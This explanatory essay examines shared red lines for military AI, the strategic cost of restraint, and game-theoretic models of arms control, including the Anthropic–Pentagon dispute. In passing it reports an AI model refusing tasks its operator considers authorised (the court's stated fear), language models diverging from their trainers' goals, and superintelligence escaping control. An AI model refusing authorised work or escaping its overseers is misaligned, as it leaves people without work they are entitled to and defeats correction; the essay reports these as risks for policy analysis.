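# Shared red lines for military AI and the strategic cost of restraint

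## What is a shared red line, and why might restraint be costly?

In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military artificial intelligence. He was speaking at a summit on the responsible military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration and the United States and China did not. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported his explanation that governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries stay free. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which he took as a reason both to press on with developing AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

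One proposed solution is a shared red line, a prohibition on a specific use or behaviour of AI that two or more rival states accept for themselves in a treaty, a joint statement or a looser understanding. If it holds, no state bears the disadvantages of restraint alone. The hard question is whether it can hold between states that distrust each other, and strategists have argued over versions of that question since the early nuclear age.

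### Two meanings of "red line"

In diplomacy, a "red line" usually means a threat. In August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States. "That would change my calculus," he said, and he spoke of "enormous consequences" (The White House, 2012). Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, class such statements as coercive diplomacy, in which one state names an act and lets another know that punishment may follow.

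Some writers on AI also use the phrase in this sense. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any AI project by the other that could upset the balance of power. In this scheme, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), crossing the red line would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the line is too vague and too hard to monitor for the threat to work reliably.

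Campaigners for AI rules use "red line" in a different sense, to mean a prohibition. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines these lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. A prohibition on a use restricts what people do with AI, so an army could be barred from fielding a lethal autonomous weapon even if it knows how to build one. Prohibiting a behaviour requires designers to build a system that will not do it even when someone orders it to.

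From here on, "red line" means a prohibition. Obama's warning demanded restraint from Syria but not from the United States. When a state accepts a prohibition for itself, its generals will want to know how much it is giving up.

### What holding back costs

The strategic cost of restraint is the military or bargaining position a state loses by not doing something a rival may do. If a state requires a person to approve every drone strike, the most obvious loss is in what its drones can do. They cannot keep attacking once jamming cuts the link to the operator, and each operator can supervise only a limited number of them. The more useful the weapon, the bigger this loss. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) summarises, argues that effective weapons have historically been hard to regulate, especially those that offer unprecedented access to enemy targets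 and a chance to dominate.

Restraint may also give an advantage to a rival that does not hold back. The rival's drones may react faster and keep fighting through jamming. Brekelmans had this advantage in mind, and Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, describe the same worry in Washington and Beijing, where each government fears that its own restraint would favour the other. The advantage can matter even without a war, because a state that everyone expects to lose a fight will tend to get less in negotiations.

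The rest of the cost comes from hedging. A state that cannot be sure what its rival is doing will build defences against the weapon it declined to build, gather intelligence on the rival's programme, and perhaps keep a research team that could produce the weapon quickly. How much it needs to hedge depends on how badly a surprise would hurt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states with a margin of time and error need not match a rival's arms in peacetime, because they can safely wait and see. Its example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the size of that margin. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

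A rival's acceptance of the same ban affects each of these costs differently. The state still gives up the capability, but the rival loses its advantage if it complies. The state can spend less on hedging only if it believes the rival is complying, and a rival can comply for years without being believed.

### The security dilemma and arms control

Hedging can also alarm other states, because a laboratory that could build a banned weapon at short notice looks to outsiders much like one that is about to. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that size could also menace every state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. When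 Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon aimed at itself.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times sees a similar spiral in AI and blames Washington. Its article *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* argues that American restrictions push China to strengthen its own technology and defences, which Washington may then read as a new threat and answer with further restrictions. American officials instead accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported. Both accounts can be true in a security dilemma.

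Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson, who was considering whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson set out three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable expense. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no advantage. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, it was better to build. He never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

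Arms control rests on the idea that enemies can have interests in common. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that a country's military relation with potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls this the most widely used definition of the term. The idea sounded odder in 1961 than it does now. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, as Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, but Schelling and Halperin placed the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

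On this view, a government can accept a red line without liking or trusting the other party, as long as it expects to be safer with the line than without it. Donald Brennan, who edited another founding volume of the field in 1961, set a stricter condition, that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk the controls introduce. A ban that one side keeps and the other secretly breaks would fail that test badly.

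No world government enforces such bargains, so they rest largely on reciprocity. Each side keeps the limit as long as the other does, and answers a breach in kind. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, though it allows that a state may take a first step alone to encourage a matching one. A state that promises to keep a ban only while its rival does is also warning that rival, so a reciprocal limit partly resembles the other sort of red line.

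### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

How well reciprocity can sustain an agreement depends on what each side would do if it could get away with cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A player who cheats can exploit a partner who cooperates and avoid being exploited by one who cheats. So both cheat, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A promise alone doesn't help, because each player would break it even if certain that the other meant to keep it.

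Cooperation is easier in the assurance game, which Jervis presents as the Stag Hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at their post. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have stag than rabbit, so each will stay if confident that the rest will. Doubt ruins the hunt, and it spreads because a hunter who voices a suspicion gives the others a reason to leave first.

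Rivals in an assurance game mostly need good information about each other, while rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need something that makes cheating less rewarding. Jervis argues that when players expect to meet repeatedly with no fixed end, the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the Stag Hunt, an assurance game, and each player would give up the power to cheat if the other were similarly bound. States do meet repeatedly, so the one-off prisoner's dilemma is probably too pessimistic a model for most weapons, though it fits better where a single breach could settle the contest for good.

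Sources disagree about which game describes AI. Brekelmans chose the prisoner's dilemma, and so did an analyst named Jin, whom Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites on the fear that adversaries will free-ride on rules or violate them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma, which is in effect an assurance game, because a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state.

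Even if they are right, restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently sure that the other is also constrained, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. That confidence is still missing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The argument about superintelligence also doesn't carry over neatly to ordinary military software. A superintelligence that escaped control could harm both rivals, whereas a better targeting system mainly harms the side that lacks it, so the incentives for restraint may well differ from one military use to another.

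### What militaries use AI for

Of the five uses of military AI that matter most here, the broadest is decision support, in which software sifts reports, flags threats and proposes courses of action to a commander. It includes reconnaissance, early warning and mission planning. The University of Notre Dame's Peace Policy cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making tended towards aggressive escalation, so requiring a person to approve the final decision may not remove the danger.

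Targeting is narrower in that the software identifies what to strike, and people may still decide whether to strike it. Kritski and Almeida cite the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as evidence of AI's growing part in this work. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. It differs from a targeting aid in the degree of human control, the requirement that a person makes, or can effectively stop, a decision to use force. States disagree on how much that requires. For example, they might disagree on whether it is enough for an officer to have a few seconds to veto a machine's choice.

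Cyber operations use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in an opponent's networks. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) lists offensive cyber capabilities among the main concerns of independent experts, partly because of the risk to nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications used to order, release or withhold nuclear weapons. Militaries could use AI in this system for many tasks short of the launch decision, from sorting radar warnings to routing messages.

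The categories overlap, and the vocabulary is unsettled. Romansky (2026) argues in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that governments, armed forces and companies still lack common definitions, which makes it harder to write a prohibition.

### Banning a use and limiting development

A red line around one of these uses differs from a limit on developing AI. Under a use ban, an army may own a capable system but must not use it for the banned purpose. The essay on the OECD site gives a civilian example in which a system may be able to monitor public spaces, but a rule forbids anyone to deploy it for mass surveillance. A limit on development applies earlier, to the chips, data centres and training runs that produce the capability. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes the Global Call's red lines as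 narrow, operational prohibitions, and the Call is not a demand for a general halt.

A narrow ban is usually easier to accept than a limit on development. A state that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions can still use it for logistics, translation or air defence. A limit on development restricts all of these uses at once because, as MIRI explains, advanced models improve broadly, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Global Times insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies.

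A use ban demands less of a state, but it leaves the capability in place, so the state might cross the line with a software update or a change of orders. Breaking a development limit takes advanced chips and large data centres, which MIRI considers more practical to monitor. Much of the recent theory of restraint concerns development. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, for example, models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It concludes that a government that cannot see what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove its restraint to a rival. To prove that it was keeping a ban on a battlefield use, the government would also have to see what its own armed forces were doing.

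## What does it cost to hold back alone?

The case for shared red lines rests on the assumption that a state puts itself at a serious disadvantage by holding back alone. Five European governments acted on that belief in 2025, when they decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to the American Society of International Law, 164 countries have ratified it, but the United States, China, India and Israel have not joined. Russia never joined either.

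On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wrote that threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly since their countries ratified the treaty, and that their forces now needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland soon announced that it would leave too.

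The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal. The three Baltic states gave notice in June and left on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February (Brussels Signal, 2025). Brussels Signal also reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finnish help. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, already at war, announced its withdrawal in June 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Russia had never been a party to the treaty and used anti-personnel mines "with extreme cynicism" (The Washington Times, 2025).

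Promises from more than 150 other countries were worth little to these governments, because hardly any of those countries was likely to invade them. A widely shared ban gives a state little relief if the rival it fears most does not join.

The withdrawals are explained by a change in the danger of invasion, though, not by Russia's absence from the treaty. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005 and Poland in 2012, according to The Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*. Russia was already outside the treaty then, and they accepted that for years. A government that accepts a ban in a calm decade may find it far too risky once tensions rise.

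Russian membership also probably would not have removed the disadvantage. Defenders lay mines to slow an attacker, and a small country that gives up its mines loses that delay against a large army, whether or not the attacker gives up its own.

Nobody has measured what these five states lost militarily by observing the ban. Critics quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) argued that anti-personnel mines have limited military utility and devastating humanitarian consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) said that leaving put civilians at unnecessary risk. The demining organisation MAG accepted that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears but still regretted their decision. Armies have laid mines for generations, so generals can estimate roughly what they give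 up without them. Many military uses of AI have no such record, so the mine withdrawals are weaker evidence of what states would lose by giving those up.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can hold back alone too. The American company Anthropic has supplied its Claude AI models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the undisputed facts.

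In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, with both limits in place. That autumn it asked the company to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

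Amodei refused in public two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds, which made it provisional. He wrote that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, though the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability.

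The Pentagon denied wanting to cross either line. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But officials objected to a supplier setting the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

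That objection is a serious one even for people who support the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei (2026) answered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that no private company should take part in operational decisions.

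President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026)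 reported.

The wider commercial damage is harder to judge. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But in its share prospectus, it put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue and warned of possible material losses, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US ranking the day after the dispute. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Parts of the government also wanted its newer Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was deploying it in April, according to press reports in the court file. A company can afford to lose a customer if its main market lies elsewhere, but a state that holds back still faces the same enemy.

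Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority held the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

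Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

The two rulings suggest different consequences for the same restraint. In Lin's view, officials wanted to make an example of a critic, so a quieter company might have kept its limits and lost only its contracts. The appeals court thought the company's restrictions on its model could justify the designation whatever Anthropic's motives. Either way, Anthropic's refusal did little to restrict the Pentagon, which could buy from other suppliers.

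### Is the price overstated?

Both sides in that dispute said they did not want fully autonomous weapons, at least for now. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. If that is right, the limits hardly hindered the armed forces in 2026, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide later.

An army loses little by declining a system that mistakes its own troops for the enemy or that its operators can't stop, and a rival that fields such a system suffers the resulting accidents. The California court treated it as undisputed that language models can diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risks grow when the models work with little or no human supervision.

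This argument gets weaker as the technology improves. While a state waits, its rival may also learn a good deal from its own early failures. But the waiting state can limit this disadvantage by continuing to test a system it has promised not to use, much as Amodei offered to research autonomous weapons while refusing to supply them.

Talk of an AI race may also exaggerate how much a state loses by holding back. Kritski and Almeida deny that AI is a race with a finish line, and they warn that treating it as one may increase the dangers both sides want to avoid. Any delay could lose a race that has a finish line, but without one, a pause means a temporary lag in some capability, which a state may be able to make up.

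Their point seems strong for most individual weapons, since armies usually copy a successful weapon or find a counter to it. It is less convincing for the most advanced AI, where a small early lead might compound into a much larger one, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They also argue that such a lead could endanger the country that has it.

### When the leader gains from binding itself

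Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. Other governments might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field and to keep that power indefinitely. They might also fear that the United States would use this power to end their independence as states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". A government that expects to be trampled has a reason to attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. This fear could be enough to start a war even if such an advantage turns out to be technically impossible.

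The United States could reduce that danger by showing that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if it could. It would still build the AI, and it would not need a matching promise from anyone. It would give up the option of overpowering its rivals in return for a lower risk of a war that would do it great harm even if it won. Patell and Guest compare this with the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war.

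The hard part of promising restraint is being believed. Suppose that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government, and that the penalty for breaking its promise would be 20. It would promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, then break the promise and still come out 80 ahead. The penalty deters the government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the model, this condition is V_D ≤ m, where V_D is the gain and m is the penalty.

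Money spent in advance doesn't solve the problem. If the government has already paid 20, domination leaves it with 80 and restraint leaves it at minus 20. The difference is still 100, so an aggressive government would be willing to pay the 20 to look peaceful.

Two other difficulties make the promise harder to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that today's penalties may not matter to a country that has become overwhelmingly strong. It might no longer care about its reputation, and a sum that seems huge now could be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. The second is that intentions change. A president may promise sincerely and then leave office, or may find the power more tempting once it is real.

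They propose several near-term measures, each probably too weak on its own. Diplomats would give assurances repeatedly and watch for signs that rivals doubted them. Developers would write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Congress would gain more control over first strikes and covert action, and more oversight of the secret programmes most likely to contain AI-derived weapons. However, new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that the weapons were close to completion, and so speed up the competition.

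Their more speculative proposals try to make a broken promise costly or impossible:

- With an escrow, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace.
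- Automatic degradation would punish an American first strike by locking or destroying important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

Patell and Guest acknowledge the weaknesses. A country with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force, and either side might try to fool the sensors a weapon uses to detect whether an attack has happened. Rivals would also need to know that no unrestricted weapons or AI systems existed elsewhere, which could require intrusive checks. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure it should.

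A more modest promise might still help. It would probably not fully reassure rivals who were certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to dominate them. But real governments are likely to doubt at least one of those things, so a little reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. The United States would gain little from the promise if no rival would have attacked anyway, and researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive attack is.

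### Which uses are expensive to give up?

Holding back alone tends to put a state at a serious disadvantage when a system already works and a likely enemy is free to use it. The disadvantage is small when the system works badly or adds little to what the state can already do. By that test, the main uses compare roughly as follows for a state whose rival has not promised to hold back.

| Use of AI | Holding back alone looks | Main reason |
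|---|---|---|
| Drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their link | Expensive | They are useful at the front, and the enemy could field them freely. |
| Intelligence analysis and operational planning | Expensive | Armed forces already use AI for this, and the time it saves helps many operations. |
| Finding weaknesses in computer networks | Expensive | A state needs the same skill to repair its own networks. |
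| Language models that choose and attack targets unsupervised | Cheap for now | Current models are too unreliable, though the price will rise as they improve. |
| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | Cheap for most nuclear states | A state whose weapons can survive a first strike gains little from speed, and a false alarm could be catastrophic. |
| Mass surveillance of a state's own citizens | Cheap in military terms | It gives little help against a foreign army. |
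| Weapons that their operators cannot reliably stop | Advantageous | They endanger the state's own forces whatever its rival does. |
| AI-enabled strikes meant to destroy a rival state | Advantageous for a clear leader | A believable promise gives rivals less reason to attack first. |

The nuclear entry is the least certain. A government that expects an enemy to destroy its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes might see value in an automatic response, which would make that option harder to give up.

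A general ban on autonomous weapons could have little effect on a country's military strength in one part and weaken it badly in another, especially if the country shares a border with the rival it fears. The ban would cover both a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact and a language model that picks its own targets. Amodei, who refused to supply fully autonomous weapons, called the partially autonomous ones used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

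## How could a shared prohibition change the calculation?

The earlier comparisons assumed that the rival had promised nothing. Suppose it now offers to accept the same ban. Whether a state should agree depends on how much it would gain if both sides held back and how likely it thinks the rival is to keep its word. An example with small numbers shows how these two factors combine, and why the rival's signature is only sometimes enough to justify agreeing.

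### When a promise is enough

Two rival states must each decide whether to deploy a new AI weapon, and neither can see the other's choice in advance. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both deploy, each gets 1, because they have spent money and made accidents more likely without either getting ahead. If one deploys alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

This is an assurance game, because each state likes mutual restraint best. Let p be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back earns 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3p. Deploying earns 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as deploying when 3p is at least 1 + p, which happens when p is at least one half.

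If each government puts the chance that the other will hold back at 40%, deploying has an expected value of 1.4 and holding back 1.2. Both deploy, although both would have preferred that neither did. If a shared ban raises each estimate to 60%, holding back is worth 1.8 and deploying 1.6, so both hold back. The ban changes their decisions by making each more confident that the other will hold back, even though the weapon is as useful as before and nobody faces a penalty.

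How much confidence a state needs depends on the stakes. Katzke and Futerman use the same scores for a race to superintelligence, except that mutual restraint scores 10, to reflect the dangers of a race. Restraint is then the better choice once p reaches one in nine. They also show how a frightened state might still decide to build. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which would be just as bad for Americans. A government that cared only about national survival would build. By the same arithmetic, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would lead that government to hold back.

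A signature on its own is poor evidence that a state intends to hold back. Even a state that plans to deploy would sign, because it earns 2 points instead of 1 if its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a threat to a state's reputation could make it keep its promise when its survival is at stake. They put more faith in verification, which works in an assurance game without changing anyone's scores. A state has no reason to cheat if its rival would see it and deploy as well.

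Jervis adds that rivals can split one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see at every step whether the other has kept its part, and loses little if it hasn't. Rivals might begin by banning an AI weapon along one stretch of border.

### When a promise changes nothing

Now change one number, so that deploying alone earns 4 points instead of 2.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
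|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both deploy | 1 each | 1 each |
| One deploys alone | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 4 for it, 0 for the other |

Deploying is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and holding back is worth 3p. Deploying is better by 1 point whatever the value of p, so a ban that only raises p does not make holding back the better choice.

A lone deployment is usually worth that much because it lets a state take something from the loser. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, but a country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If it arms alone, it gains 1 and the rival loses 2. If both arm, each has spent 1 for nothing. On this reasoning, the same drone could be worth 2 to a government content with its borders and 4 to one planning an invasion.

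Nobody can look these numbers up, so it is often unclear which game fits a weapon. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle conflicts, used an AI model to match 604 risks involving several parties to six standard games. The average risk fitted about three. In one resulting scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous strike drones. It is a prisoner's dilemma because a side that fielded the drones alone would gain "a decisive edge in the air". If the drones often misfired and the edge was slight, the same negotiation could be an assurance game.

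*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two evenly matched countries and similarly finds that their choices depend on their beliefs. Governments tend to rush when they expect the benefits of being first to exceed the risks of rushing. When they think the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. Good evidence that a weapon is unreliable may therefore do more to encourage restraint than another country signing the prohibition.

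### What retaliation adds

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep a ban if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose a state breaks the ban for one period and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Its rival notices with probability d, and if it does, both sides deploy for the next W periods before they return to the ban. In each of those periods the violator gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The expected loss is 2dW, so a state does at least as well by keeping the ban when 2dW ≥ 1.

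If the rival would notice half of all breaches, one period of retaliation is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating, but if it would notice only one in ten, retaliation has to last five periods. The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught. If d is the chance of being caught in each period, that state can expect 1/d periods of extra gain before it loses 2W over W periods of retaliation.

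The more a state could gain by breaking the ban, the stronger the threatened retaliation must be. If breaking the ban earned 10 points instead of 4, the gain would be 7, and with even odds of detection the retaliation would have to last seven periods. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that a punishment that only matches the offence may not be enough. For example, deploying one illegal drone in response to another might be fair but too weak to deter violations.

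Monitoring raises d, and it can also reduce what a defector gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in a prisoner's dilemma, a country will accept the burdens of monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperation. In the example, that gain is 2 points a period, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual deployment. The burdens can include lost secrets, which Katzke and Futerman, following Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, see as a main reason why arms control is rare.

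The condition 2dW ≥ 1 rests on several assumptions, and any of them can fail:

- The future counts as much as the present. To a government that values each period half as much as the one before, even endless retaliation is worth only one period's loss, so it would need at least even odds of detection to deter it. If both sides know when the contest will end, nobody can punish cheating in the last period, and the agreement may unravel backwards from there.
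- The breach does not settle the contest. If the cheat gains enough to win outright, the later periods never come. The rival must act before then, and faster AI may leave it less time.
- The injured side really does retaliate. Retaliation costs it 2 points a period, just as it costs the cheat, so it may prefer to forgive. A cheat that expects forgiveness has little to fear.
- Nobody raises a false alarm. If an innocent state would set off retaliation with probability f, cheating adds only d − f to the risk, and the condition becomes roughly 2(d − f)W ≥ 1. Longer retaliation deters more cheating but makes every mistake more expensive.
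- Governments keep the same aims. A state that scores a lone deployment at 2 today may score it at 4 after a change of leader.
- Only two states matter. A third that never signed can make restraint costly for both, and their threats against each other will not deter it.

Repeated interaction may intensify competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons," or the chance of a preemptive strike made the competition more intense. Cooperation became possible only when the model included dangers that threatened both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

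### Four ways a ban could make restraint cheaper

The simplest benefit is that the rival gives up the same weapon. In the example, that lifts the restrained state from 0 points to 3. In practice, the gain depends on what else the rival can build. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers. Downs and colleagues note that it did little to restrict improvements in missiles and launchers, so both countries could keep adding to their nuclear capabilities. A ban on drones that pick their own targets might have the same weakness if armies switched to drones whose operator approves a target every second. A wider ban would cover those drones too, but states would have to give up more to accept it.

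A clear red line also gives both sides the same standard. Without one, a state that gives its officers five seconds to veto a strike may consider itself restrained, while a rival that gives its officers a minute considers this a breach. If the rival retaliates, the misunderstanding harms both sides.

States first have to agree on where to draw the red line. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that there are almost always several possible agreements that both sides would prefer to none, but that they rank these differently. A five-second window for an officer's veto and a one-minute window might both be better than no rule, but a state with faster drones will want the shorter one. Fearon's model also complicates the usual view that a long relationship helps cooperation. A long relationship makes retaliation a stronger threat, but it also makes good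 terms worth more, because both sides will live with them for longer. Each side may therefore hold out for better terms, which could delay or prevent an agreement.

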